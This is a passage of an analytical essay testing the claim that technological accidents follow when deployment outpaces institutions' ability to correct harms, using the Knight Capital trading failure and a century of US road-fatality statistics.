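# Deployment speed, steering capacity and the risk of technological accidents

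## The claim that accidents follow when deployment outruns steering

Writers on technology and public policy often claim that a technology becomes dangerous when its use grows faster than institutions can notice its harms, decide what to do and enforce the decision. People have said this about factory machinery, motor cars, automated share trading and, more recently, artificial intelligence. If they are right, slowing the spread of the technology or getting better at correcting mistakes could prevent accidents. The claim is hard to check, because after almost any accident somebody can point to a correction that came too late. A test would therefore need to define "faster" beforehand and specify how to measure institutions' ability to respond.

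### The terms

*Deployment speed* is how fast the use of a technology grows per year, measured in whatever unit suits it, such as vehicle-kilometres, flights, lending or users. *Steering capacity* is the ability of institutions to detect a harm, decide on a correction and make it effective. Governments can steer, and so can a company's engineers, an insurer or a court. One way to measure steering capacity is by *response time*, the time from the first sign of a harm to a correction that works. If a correction fails or makes matters worse, the response time continues until another one works.

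*Exposure* is the amount of use during which an accident could happen, such as kilometres driven or flights flown, and the *accident rate* is the number of accidents or deaths per unit of exposure. The total is, by definition, exposure multiplied by the rate. This matters for the history of road deaths. Suppose people in a country drive 10 billion kilometres a year and there are 20 road deaths per billion kilometres, or 200 a year. If driving doubles and the rate stays the same, deaths rise to 400 a year, even though steering has not worsened. If driving doubles while safety improvements cut the rate to 15, deaths still rise to 300.

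A rising accident toll during fast growth is no evidence for the claim, because more use can raise the toll even if the accident rate stays the same. The version worth testing is that, for the same amount of use, accidents are more frequent or more severe where deployment has outrun steering.

### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn put forward an early version of this claim in 1922. He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from the laws, customs and institutions by which people adapt to it, and argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first. He called the delay before the rest catches up "cultural lag".

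Ogburn's main worked example is about accidents. Ogburn judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870, American industry was injuring enough workers to justify laws that would compensate them automatically. The states passed such laws around 1915, a lag of about half a century. Germany had a scheme by 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay. American law at first became worse for injured workers, because from the 1840s the courts developed defences that shielded employers from their suits.

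The later date in this calculation is certain because statutes are dated, but the earlier one rests on an estimate and a judgment. Nobody had counted industrial accidents in 1870, so Ogburn took a death rate from 1913, about one a year for every thousand men in industry, transport and trade, and applied it to the 3.5 million men who did such work in 1870. He judged that the resulting 3,500 deaths were enough to call for a law. Somebody with a different view of what employers owed their workers would choose a different starting date. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea of cultural lag survived its critics, traces the idea's appeal to this mixture of measurement and judgment. Critics attacked it as subjective, but it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing only to measure.

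In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the lag is hard to avoid even for people who expect it. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control and illustrated it with the motor car. In 1908 a government could have redirected the car's development with little trouble, but it could not have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the smog was obvious, but cities, jobs and other industries depended on cars as they were.

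The dilemma also complicates the claim. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. Steering therefore requires some deployment. Regulators may learn very little from a technology that spreads very slowly, and a measure that treats speed only as a threat will not account for this.

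Collingridge's own remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can undo. According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a decision is "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage, which they can soon repair. A system is easy to control when responding to an error takes little time and the error does little damage while it lasts. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the remedies, which include keeping several technical options alive and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Such measures give institutions more time to respond, though they do not make the institutions any quicker.

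Croy, a philosopher, doubts that anyone can apply the advice when it matters most. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring for it either, so a developer could not have told which path was more corrigible. Collingridge answered that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how its surroundings will affect it. Both seem partly right. An engineer can find out early how long it takes to recall a product or switch it off, but Croy's objection holds for the time it would take to detect a harm that nobody has yet imagined.

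Lawyers and policy writers have a narrower version, the *pacing problem*, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, treats it as normal for rules to follow innovations and reserves the term for an "inordinate and unreasonable lag". This definition leaves open how much lag is unreasonable, the same weakness as in Ogburn's starting date.

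Some writers deny that the law should try to keep up with technology. Rinehart (2025), writing about bills to regulate AI in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that people misread the gap between technology and law, and that holding back has value because a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and concludes that law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves, partly because of regulatory capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the firms they oversee. These are good objections to hasty legislation, but they weaken the claim about accidents less, because a hurried statute that fails to correct a problem does not shorten the response time. They do rule out using the number of laws passed per year to measure steering capacity.

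### A ratio, a difference and a race between two times

"Deployment outruns steering" could be measured in several ways. The most familiar is a ratio of rates, deployment speed divided by the speed of correction. *The Acceleration Paradox* (AK, 2026), a self-published book about AI whose author uses only those initials, proposes as a law that the faster a technology changes, relative to how fast people find and fix its faults, the greater the danger. A second measure, the *speed-steering gap*, is deployment speed minus the rate at which safety advances, in the same units. A third divides the response time by the time available before the harm becomes serious.

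These do not always agree. For example, two imaginary countries inspect motor vehicles for safety. Each year, Country A adds 20,000 vehicles and enough inspection capacity for 10,000, while Country B adds 200,000 vehicles and enough capacity for 160,000. Both start with spare capacity for 60,000 vehicles, and both would need three years to train inspectors beyond those already planned.

| | Country A | Country B | Which looks worse |
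|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rates | 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2.0 | 200,000 ÷ 160,000 = 1.25 | A |
| Speed-steering gap | 10,000 vehicles a year | 40,000 vehicles a year | B |
| Time available | 60,000 ÷ 10,000 = 6 years | 60,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.5 years | |
| Ratio of times | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2.0 | B |

A is in more trouble as measured by the ratio of rates, but B is by the gap and the ratio of times. The ratio of times is higher for B only because its inspectors take three years to train. If B could train them in six months, its ratio of times would fall to 0.33 and A would look worse again. The ratio of times can agree with either of the other measures because it depends on spare capacity and training time, which they leave out.

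Which form to use depends on the question. Once the spare capacity is gone, half of A's additional vehicles go uninspected, compared with a fifth of B's. The ratio of rates is therefore the better guide to the risk in any one additional vehicle, and hence to the accident rate. The gap is the better guide to the total number of unsafe vehicles. The ratio of times is relevant to whether anyone can still act before trouble starts.

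The ratio and the gap also lead to different predictions. If a country doubles both its deployment speed and the rate at which it improves safety, the ratio of rates stays the same but the gap doubles. With data on enough countries, researchers could test whether accidents track the ratio or the gap more closely. The gap often can't be calculated, because it requires both quantities in the same units and few people measure safety work in vehicle-kilometres or flights. A ratio can combine different units, such as kilometres per inspector, but then a value of 1 has no special meaning and the ratio is useful only for ranking. If steering capacity is constant or falling, the ratio of rates is no longer meaningful.

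AK expresses the idea as a ratio, R = L/H. L is the time it takes to notice a problem, decide and act, which is close to response time. H is the "oversight half-life", the time until half of what the last human review verified is no longer true. AK advises keeping R below 1 and holds that control is lost above that.

H, the half-life of verified facts, differs from the time available. If verified facts go stale at a steady proportional rate, the share still true when the correction arrives is 2 to the power of minus R, which is 71 per cent at R = 0.5, 50 per cent at R = 1 and 25 per cent at R = 2. The decline is smooth, with no threshold at R = 1. Using a half-life is a convention, and a reviewer who cared about the first tenth to go stale would set the limit elsewhere. With time available as the denominator, a ratio of 1 means that the correction arrives just as the damage is done. The plainer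 ratio, response time over time available, is therefore more useful.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

For most technologies, measuring both of those times on one scale takes a lot of guesswork. AK opens with a case in which both were a matter of minutes and the official record is unusually full. Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, investigated Knight and closed the case with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

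In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The router ran on eight servers. A technician missed one, no second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. That server still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The routine had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the routine. The new code reused the flag that had switched the old routine on.

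When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, 212 customer orders carrying that flag went through the faulty routine, and it kept sending out orders for each of them with nothing to tell it to stop. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up holding some $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing some $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. The loss came to more than $460 million. (AK gives about $440 million.)

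Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was meant to protect, fell behind when volumes were high, and had no connection to a control that could stop trading. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old routine on those servers too.

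The response time, counted from the market open, was 45 minutes. The time available depends on how large a position or loss is considered acceptable. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, and at their average rate of growth they would have passed it in under a second. By that limit, the response time was more than 3,000 times the time available. If a tenth of the final loss were acceptable instead, the time available would be four and a half minutes, assuming the loss grew evenly, and the ratio would be 10.

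A third way to count follows the definition of response time most closely, because it starts at the first sign of harm. Between 8:01 that morning and the open, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The episode ended 134 minutes after 8:01, and the market opened 89 minutes after 8:01, so the ratio is about 1.5.

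All three figures are above 1, so it is fairly safe to conclude that steering was too slow, but the exact ratio is close to arbitrary. The diagnosis also depends on which figure is used. On the first two, the problem appears to be the speed of the machines. On the third, staff had an hour and a half before any faulty order went out, and they lost that time because nobody was responsible for reading those e-mails.

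AK's claim that Knight's oversight half-life had collapsed to seconds fits the case badly, because nothing Knight had verified became outdated that morning. The code on the eighth server was years old, and Knight had been wrong about it since the installation.

The pacing problem does not fit this case well either, because the legislature and the regulator had acted in time and the steering failed inside the firm. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against this kind of error, and most of it was in force from July 2011. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under that rule.

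The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, so any sensible ratio of times would have been well above 1 for more than a year before the accident. The SEC's order refers to several earlier incidents involving erroneous orders and describes one in detail, a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data. Knight therefore had smaller faults under the same weak controls before the large one in August 2012. This suggests that the ratio is a better guide to how bad a fault can become than to when one will start, which is consistent with the SEC's statement that, without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

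### Four conditions for a real test

Knight is an illustration, and people chose it because it ended badly. Longer lists of cases have the same problem. *The third path, and the pattern it explains*, a companion page to AK's book, sorts five historical cases by R. It puts Knight, the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 and the Chernobyl reactor accident at 1 or above, and commercial aviation and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, below 1. AK supplies no measured L or H for any of them, apart from rough orders of magnitude for Knight. Someone who knew only which cases had ended badly could have written the same list. Evidence for the claim would have to meet four conditions.

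1. Researchers measure steering independently of the accidents. Inspectors per thousand vehicles would do, or the time a firm needs to recall a product. "The controls must have been weak, since the system crashed" would not. At Knight a drill could have timed how long staff took to disconnect the router. Croy's objection sets a limit here, because no drill can time the detection of a harm that nobody has thought of.

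2. They measure it before the accidents happen. Accidents change steering: governments hire inspectors after a disaster, so a later count would find strong steering alongside a bad record. Investigators who arrive afterwards also find weaknesses that they would not have looked for in a firm where nothing had gone wrong.

3. Speed and steering together predict accidents better than speed alone. If fast growth is just as good a predictor by itself, the second half of the claim adds nothing. Statisticians would look for an *interaction effect*, meaning that the effect of speed on accidents depends on the level of steering. Fast growth might add ten deaths per billion kilometres where corrections take a decade, for instance, and two where they take a year. It is worth running the same comparison against steering alone, in case speed is the part that adds nothing.

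4. The measure predicts cases that nobody used to build it. An analyst who is free to choose among three forms, several starting times and several definitions of serious harm can make Knight come out at 1.5 or at 3,000, and with that much freedom a good fit to known disasters means little. The analyst has to fix the form and the threshold on one set of cases and then apply them to another, which must include technologies that spread fast under weak steering and had no serious accident.

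## Road traffic: a century of growing use and falling death rates

Road traffic is a good first test of the claim, because for about a century governments have estimated how far people drive as well as counting how many die. Researchers can therefore tell a rise in the accident rate from a rise in exposure. The United States has one of the longest series. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration, covers every year from 1900 to 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) adds a provisional figure for one more year. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.)

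### Driving, deaths and safety rules in the United States

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1941 | 334 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 2,247 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2010 | 2,967 | 32,999 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
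| 2025 (estimate) | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The death rate peaked in 1909 and the number of deaths in 1972. Between 1909 and 2025 the distance driven rose nearly 1,300-fold and deaths rose 31-fold, so the rate fell by almost 98 per cent. (One death per 100 million miles is about 6.2 per billion kilometres.)

The earliest death rates are uncertain. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated the miles driven. Comparisons that start in 1923 are therefore more reliable than those that start in 1909. Even for 1923, the Council, a safety charity, gives a rate of 18.65, well below FHWA's 21.02.

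American governments brought in safety rules piecemeal. Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, but Missouri did not test them until 1952, and South Dakota had no licences until 1954. The first national manual of standard signs, signals and road markings came out in 1935, and in 1956 Congress agreed to pay for most of the Interstate motorway network. Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars until 1966, when it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, pushed the states to run safety programmes. By then, according to FHWA figures, about 1.5 million people had died on American roads.

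Seat belts took longer still to go from legal requirement to wide use. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that federal law required carmakers to fit belts from 1968, but that no state made people wear them until New York did in 1985, when only 19 per cent of Americans used them. It puts use at about 68 per cent by 1995, when 49 states had some kind of belt law, and at about 92 per cent in 2023.

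The death rate fell by 88 per cent between 1909 and 1966. Dating the harm from the first year and the correction from the second gives a lag of 57 years, longer than Ogburn's half-century for injured workers, but leaves out that fall. The rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year from 1923 to 1965 and by 3.4 per cent a year from 1965 to 2010, so the long-run trend hardly changed when federal regulation arrived. States, cities, road engineers and carmakers may have been steering all along. Or the easy improvements may have come first, and keeping up the pace after 1965 may have taken regulation. It is also possible that much of the fall had little to do with steering.

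### Why deaths can rise while driving gets safer

Road deaths equal the distance driven multiplied by the death rate per unit of distance. If the distance grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the death rate falls by a fraction *s*, annual deaths are multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*). For example, if traffic grows by 7 per cent and the rate falls by 4 per cent, deaths rise by about 2.7 per cent, since 1.07 × 0.96 ≈ 1.027. After ten such years, the death rate would be about a third lower, but annual deaths would be about 31 per cent higher.

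Deaths rise whenever *g* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 4.2 per cent in this example and close to *s* whenever *s* is small. The difference *g* − *s* is a speed-steering gap in percentage points a year, provided one is willing to count a falling death rate as steering. FHWA's and NHTSA's figures give these average yearly changes:

| Period | Traffic | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
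| 1923–1941 | +7.9% | −3.3% | +4.3% |
| 1946–1961 | +5.3% | −4.2% | +0.9% |
| 1961–1972 | +5.0% | −1.0% | +4.0% |
| 1972–1992 | +2.9% | −4.5% | −1.7% |
| 1992–2010 | +1.6% | −2.5% | −1.0% |
| 2010–2021 | +0.5% | +2.0% | +2.5% |
| 2021–2025 | +1.5% | −5.5% | −4.1% |

The last column can be derived from the other two, so it adds no evidence. The death rate is more informative. Traffic grew at almost the same pace from 1946 to 1961 as from 1961 to 1972, but the death rate fell four times as fast in the earlier period. Faster traffic growth therefore does not explain why safety improved more slowly in the 1960s.

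Traffic growth can also raise the death rate itself, however. Kopits and Cropper (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, note that two cars collide only if they are in the same place at the same time and neither driver avoids the crash. For each kilometre a car travels, its chance of meeting another car is proportional to total traffic divided by the length of the road network. If traffic doubles on the same roads and drivers get no better at avoiding each other, two-car crashes per kilometre travelled also double. Deployment, in the form of traffic, could thus outrun steering, in the form of road-building. In the United States, other changes more than offset this effect. Traffic per mile of road rose about 30-fold between 1923 and 2024, while the death rate fell by 94 per cent.

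The identity holds whatever made the rate fall. Governments may have enforced speed limits, surgeons may have become better at saving the injured, or people who used to walk along dangerous roads may have bought cars. Counting any fall in the rate as steering would also violate the first of the four conditions for a real test, which requires researchers to measure steering independently of the accidents.

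### Smeed's law

If deaths followed automatically from the number of vehicles, steering would have nothing left to explain. A formula by the British statistician R. J. Smeed seemed for a while to show just that. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries, and fitted the formula to 20 of them with data for 1938:

D = 0.0003 × (N × P²)^(1/3)

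D is road deaths in a year, N the number of registered vehicles and P the population. Dividing by N gives deaths per vehicle, 0.0003 × (N/P)^(−2/3), the version most people quote. Koren and Borsos (2009) point out in *GDP, vehicle ownership and fatality rate* that dividing by P gives deaths per person, 0.0003 × (N/P)^(1/3), which rise with vehicle ownership. If the number of vehicles doubles and the population stays the same, deaths per vehicle fall by 37 per cent but total deaths rise by 26 per cent.

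The formula predicted road deaths fairly well for a long time. For the United States in 1972, with 119 million vehicles and about 210 million people, it gives 52,000 deaths, close to the true figure of 55,600. For 2024, with 298 million vehicles and about 340 million people, it gives 98,000, two and a half times the true figure. In the United Kingdom it worked until about 1966, but by 2000 it gave about four times the true figure.

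Gaudry and Fridstrøm (2023), in *Road traffic intensity of GDP and the explanation of national peaks*, refitted Smeed's formula to two sets of data. The exponent on vehicles was 0.41 in the figures for 1938 to 1946, not far from Smeed's one third. It was −0.06 in 918 observations from 1965 to 1998, so more vehicles went with slightly fewer deaths. In 1973 or 1974, about when the relationship stopped holding, Smeed told an audience in Montreal that he did not know why it held.

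Part of the apparent regularity in Smeed's law comes from the formula itself. The number of vehicles, N, is on both sides of the per-vehicle version, so deaths per vehicle would fall as vehicles per person rose even if deaths had nothing to do with vehicles. The law's failure still matters to the argument about steering, because the geographer John Adams had used the law to argue that safer cars, roads and drivers made no difference. Adams tested it on 62 countries in 1980 and concluded that drivers must have taken enough extra risk to cancel every improvement. By then the rich countries were already departing from the law's predictions.

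Koren and Borsos replaced it with a curve that rises and then falls, D/P = *a* × (N/P) × e^(−*b*N/P), which they fitted to 139 countries in 2007. With their values (*a* = 230 deaths per 100,000 people, *b* = 4.4), deaths per person peak at 0.20 to 0.25 vehicles per person. Almost all African countries were still on the rising side. Countries with the same level of vehicle ownership had very different death rates, and Koren and Borsos warn that no country will follow the curve without effort.

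### Koornstra's model of growth and adaptation

Matthijs Koornstra, of the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, wanted to explain why deaths rise and then fall. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, started from two curves. Traffic grows along an S-shaped path towards a ceiling, because people have limited time, space and energy for driving. The death rate falls along a path that psychologists use to describe learning. Since both depend on time, Koornstra could write one in terms of the other. The general equation has extra exponents to allow for different S-curves, but the simplest case is

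F_t = z × V_t × (V_max / V_(t−τ) − 1)^y

F_t is deaths in year *t*, V_t is vehicle-kilometres in that year, V_max is the ceiling on vehicle-kilometres, τ is a delay in years, and *z* and *y* are constants estimated from the data. The bracket is the growth still to come divided by the growth already achieved, as it stood τ years earlier. The bracket and the death rate are both large early in the growth of traffic, and both go to zero as traffic nears its ceiling.

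An earlier study by Koornstra's colleague Siem Oppe had found *y* to be about 0.5 in six countries. With that value and no delay, death rates are in the proportions 3, 1 and 1/3 when traffic is at a tenth, half and nine tenths of its ceiling. Multiplying by traffic gives deaths in the proportions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Deaths therefore peak when traffic is at half its ceiling, which is also when it is growing fastest. In this special case, deaths are proportional to the square root of the yearly increase in traffic, so they depend on how quickly traffic is growing and not separately on how much there is. This is an unusually exact version of the claim about speed. A delay moves the peak later.

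Koornstra fitted the model to Japan, West Germany and Great Britain from the early 1950s to 1990, and to the United States from 1923 and again from 1949. Even without the model, West Germany's traffic growth rate, shifted forward by ten years, follows almost the same line as its death rate. The estimated delay was about nine years for most countries. For the United States after 1949, the fitted values stayed within 5 per cent of actual mileage and about 8 per cent of actual deaths.

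The fit is less impressive than it sounds because Koornstra added a long wave to each curve, with a period of 36 years in Japan, 38 in West Germany and 22 in Great Britain. Forty years of data contain one or two such waves, and a curve that flexible will fit almost any smooth series. Koornstra left the wave out for the longer American series, where the war had disrupted it, and the errors in the number of deaths were very large there.

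Forecasts are a better test of the model. It implied fewer than 1,000 deaths in Great Britain in 2020, though Koornstra warned that this might be too optimistic if the ceiling on traffic was higher than estimated. The actual number was 1,460, in a pandemic year with unusually little driving. The model also predicts that death rates will fall towards zero, but the American rate was higher in 2020 than in 2010.

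The estimated delay of nine or ten years comes from comparing the traffic curve with the death curve, and nobody measured how long planners, owners or police took to respond. Koornstra describes the delay as society's response time, since planners need years to build safer roads, owners replace old cars slowly and people take time to obey new laws.

Koornstra also argued that traffic growth improves safety. Rising traffic pays for motorways and brings in newer cars, and Koornstra thought safety would hardly improve without this renewal. It is less clear how a change in the pace of growth affects safety. According to the summary, slower traffic growth seems to be followed by a stalled or even rising death rate, but according to the discussion of the results, progress stalls because of faster growth. These two accounts have opposite implications for slowing down a technology.

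The case for slowing deployment depends heavily on a dispute between Koornstra and another researcher, Minter, about what makes death rates fall. Minter held that a country learns from accumulated driving, so that its death rate falls with the total number of kilometres ever driven, while Koornstra held that it falls with time. If Minter is right, a country that drives its first trillion kilometres in ten years loses as many lives over that distance as one that takes thirty. If Koornstra is right, the faster country loses more, because it does more of its driving while roads and cars are still dangerous. Koornstra argued that time fits the data as well or better, and that experience cannot easily explain why deaths fell more steeply than injuries. The evidence is weak, because time and accumulated driving both rise steadily and their effects are hard to separate.

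### Eighteen national peaks in five years

Road deaths in the United States, Japan and Italy peaked within two years of each other, even though the United States adopted the car decades before the other two. This is surprising on Koornstra's account, in which each country's own traffic curve determines when its deaths peak. Gaudry and Fridstrøm count 18 countries whose road deaths peaked between 1970 and 1974. Nine of them, including France, West Germany, Italy and the United States, peaked in 1972. Great Britain and Sweden had peaked in the mid-1960s, and a few others, such as Spain and Hungary, peaked much later.

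Several familiar explanations for the peaks in road deaths do not fit the timing. The peaks of 1972 and 1973 came before the oil crisis of October 1973. France introduced speed limits outside towns in March 1973 and the United States lowered its limits in March 1974, both after deaths had peaked. The post-war baby boom lowered the average quality of drivers most around 1980, so deaths in these countries should have peaked then if young drivers were the cause. Income does not explain the peaks well either, because countries reached them at very different levels of income per person. Gaudry and Fridstrøm find congestion more plausible, but hardly any country has figures on it that go back far enough.

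Gaudry and Fridstrøm's own explanation is the *road traffic intensity of GDP*, meaning vehicle-kilometres driven per unit of national output. GDP counts only final goods and services, but an economy with many factories also moves parts and materials between firms. That traffic causes deaths without adding separately to GDP. They argue that rich countries began to shift such production to poorer ones in the early 1970s, and that some of the road deaths moved with it. They added traffic intensity to a model with about a dozen other variables, including petrol prices, speed limits and seat-belt rules. They estimated the model on data for 12 countries and Quebec from 1965 to 1999, and report results fully consistent with their explanation.

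If Gaudry and Fridstrøm are right, deaths could start to fall without any institution noticing a harm or correcting it. But their ratio, traffic per unit of GDP, has distance driven as its numerator, which is a measure of exposure. The model already includes GDP per person and has no separate measure of traffic, so adding the ratio brings exposure back in, which should help to predict deaths. The American timing also fits imperfectly. Traffic intensity measured by fuel peaked in 1972, the same year as deaths, but measured by mileage, which they consider the better version, it peaked in 1977.

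We also cannot rule out the oil crisis as an explanation for the timing of the American peak, because deaths in 1972 were less than 1 per cent higher than in 1973. In 1974, with fuel short and speed limits lower, traffic fell by 2.5 per cent and the death rate by 14 per cent. Deaths were back above 51,000 by 1979, so without the drop in 1974 the peak might well have come later. But steering does not explain the cluster of peaks much better, because eighteen governments with different laws would all have had to become effective within about five years.

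### Did regulation save lives?

Kopits and Cropper examined the causes more directly, using data on 32 countries from 1963 to 2002. They attribute most of the fall in vehicle occupant deaths per kilometre to less alcohol abuse, better medical care and fewer young drivers. They could not explain part of the long-term improvement for pedestrians. Drink-driving laws count as steering, and perhaps trauma care does too, but the age of the population does not.

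The best-known attack on regulation came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1975. He fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965 and used it to predict later death rates without the 1966 standards. Actual death rates were close to the prediction, although engineering studies implied that the new equipment should have cut them. Peltzman attributed this to *risk compensation*, or offsetting behaviour, in which people who feel better protected drive faster or less carefully and so put pedestrians in more danger.

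Peltzman's result is visible even in the raw figures. The death rate fell by 2.5 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965 and by 2.6 per cent a year from 1965 to 1972. But the rate rose by 12 per cent between 1961 and 1966, so anyone who took those five years as the earlier trend would credit regulation with a sharp turnaround.

Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's analysis mixed cars, which the standards covered, with motorcycles and other vehicles, which they did not. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that the conclusion changed with the form of the equation. Gaudry and Fridstrøm add that the strongest variable in Peltzman's model was a time trend. Including such a trend means assuming that whatever had been making roads safer would have continued on its own, which is close to assuming his conclusion.

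Researchers have disagreed about how far drivers compensate for safety measures by taking more risks. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in 1982 that drivers cancel out safety measures unless something changes the level of risk they are willing to accept. Koornstra thought that compensation was partial and temporary, because drivers judge a manoeuvre against the average risk they are used to. As roads become safer, overtaking that once seemed acceptable gradually begins to seem reckless.

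Maheshri and Winston think that most research on car safety could not detect compensation even if it existed. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash. Police records cover only people who crashed, and laboratory tests begin with the crash, so both can measure only the chance of dying in a crash. If belts cut that chance by 45 per cent but make wearers crash 20 per cent more often, they reduce the chance of dying on the road by 34 per cent (1 − 0.55 × 1.2). Crash records will still show a 45 per cent reduction. Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, which also distorts comparisons between people who wear them and people who don't.

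They report that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent in laboratory and crash-record studies, but by only about 10 per cent in studies of whole states or countries. They attribute the gap to this bias and consider the lower figure more plausible. Their criticism of crash data is sound, but the lower figure is doubtful. People would have to crash 64 per cent more often when wearing a belt for riskier driving alone to reduce a 45 per cent benefit to 10 per cent. Liran Einav and Alma Cohen found no support for such compensating behaviour in their 2003 study of state belt laws, which Maheshri and Winston praise.

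Part of the gap may arise because some of the whole-state studies measure the effect of a law, which changes the habits of only some drivers. If wearing a belt reduces a driver's risk of death by 45 per cent and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent, driver deaths fall by about 12 per cent.

Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. That comparison ignores the distance Americans drove, which rose by 18 per cent. Deaths per mile fell by about 17.5 per cent. If wearing a belt reduces the risk of death by 45 per cent, the increase in use would account for a fall of at most 14.5 per cent. These figures cannot show that belts caused the improvement, but they give no reason to prefer the lower estimate.

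Drivers probably compensate for some safety devices more than others by taking more risks. In 2006 Winston, Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. Maheshri, Winston and a co-author later used differences in when carmakers added driver-assistance systems to otherwise identical versions of the same car, and found that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a laboratory test whether a correction has worked, and waiting for reliable road data adds to the response time.

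### Slow traffic growth and rising deaths

Kopits and Cropper's figures for 1970 to 1999 show no tendency for death rates to fall less where traffic grew more. We would expect that pattern if fast growth overwhelmed steering capacity.

| Country | Growth in traffic | Fall in deaths per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 448% | 81% |
| Japan | 238% | 86% |
| Austria | 207% | 86% |
| Germany | 168% | 87% |
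| United States | 144% | 68% |
| Netherlands | 127% | 85% |
| Sweden | 88% | 76% |

Across the 16 countries with figures for the whole period, death rates fell somewhat more where traffic grew faster (rank correlation about 0.5). Part of this correlation is mechanical, because traffic is the denominator of the death rate. Countries that started with very dangerous roads also had more room to improve. Still, the speed of traffic growth alone is a poor predictor. The United States had middling growth but made the least progress of the 16.

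American road deaths rose by 31 per cent between 2010 and 2021, while traffic grew by only 5.6 per cent. In the European Union, deaths fell by about a third over the same period. The pandemic accounts for much of the American increase but not all of it, since deaths had already risen by 15 per cent between 2014 and 2016, while traffic grew by 5 per cent.

In 2020 Americans drove 11 per cent fewer miles than in 2019, but 7 per cent more of them died in road crashes, so the death rate per mile rose by a fifth. A common explanation is that emptier roads let people drive faster, so the sudden fall in traffic may have made each remaining mile more dangerous.

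The claim could still hold if steering capacity in the United States had weakened or stood still while other rich countries improved theirs. This may have happened, but showing it would require a measure of steering capacity taken before deaths began to rise, such as police hours per mile or the share of roads with safer junctions. The ratio of traffic growth to safety improvement cannot show it, because the death rate was rising.

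Since 2021 traffic has grown about three times as fast as in the decade before, and the death rate has fallen by 5.5 per cent a year. NHTSA's press release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) puts deaths in the first half of that year at 16,750, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025, and traffic grew by 0.8 per cent between the two periods.

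## Aviation: rapid growth with strong steering, and the Boeing 737 MAX

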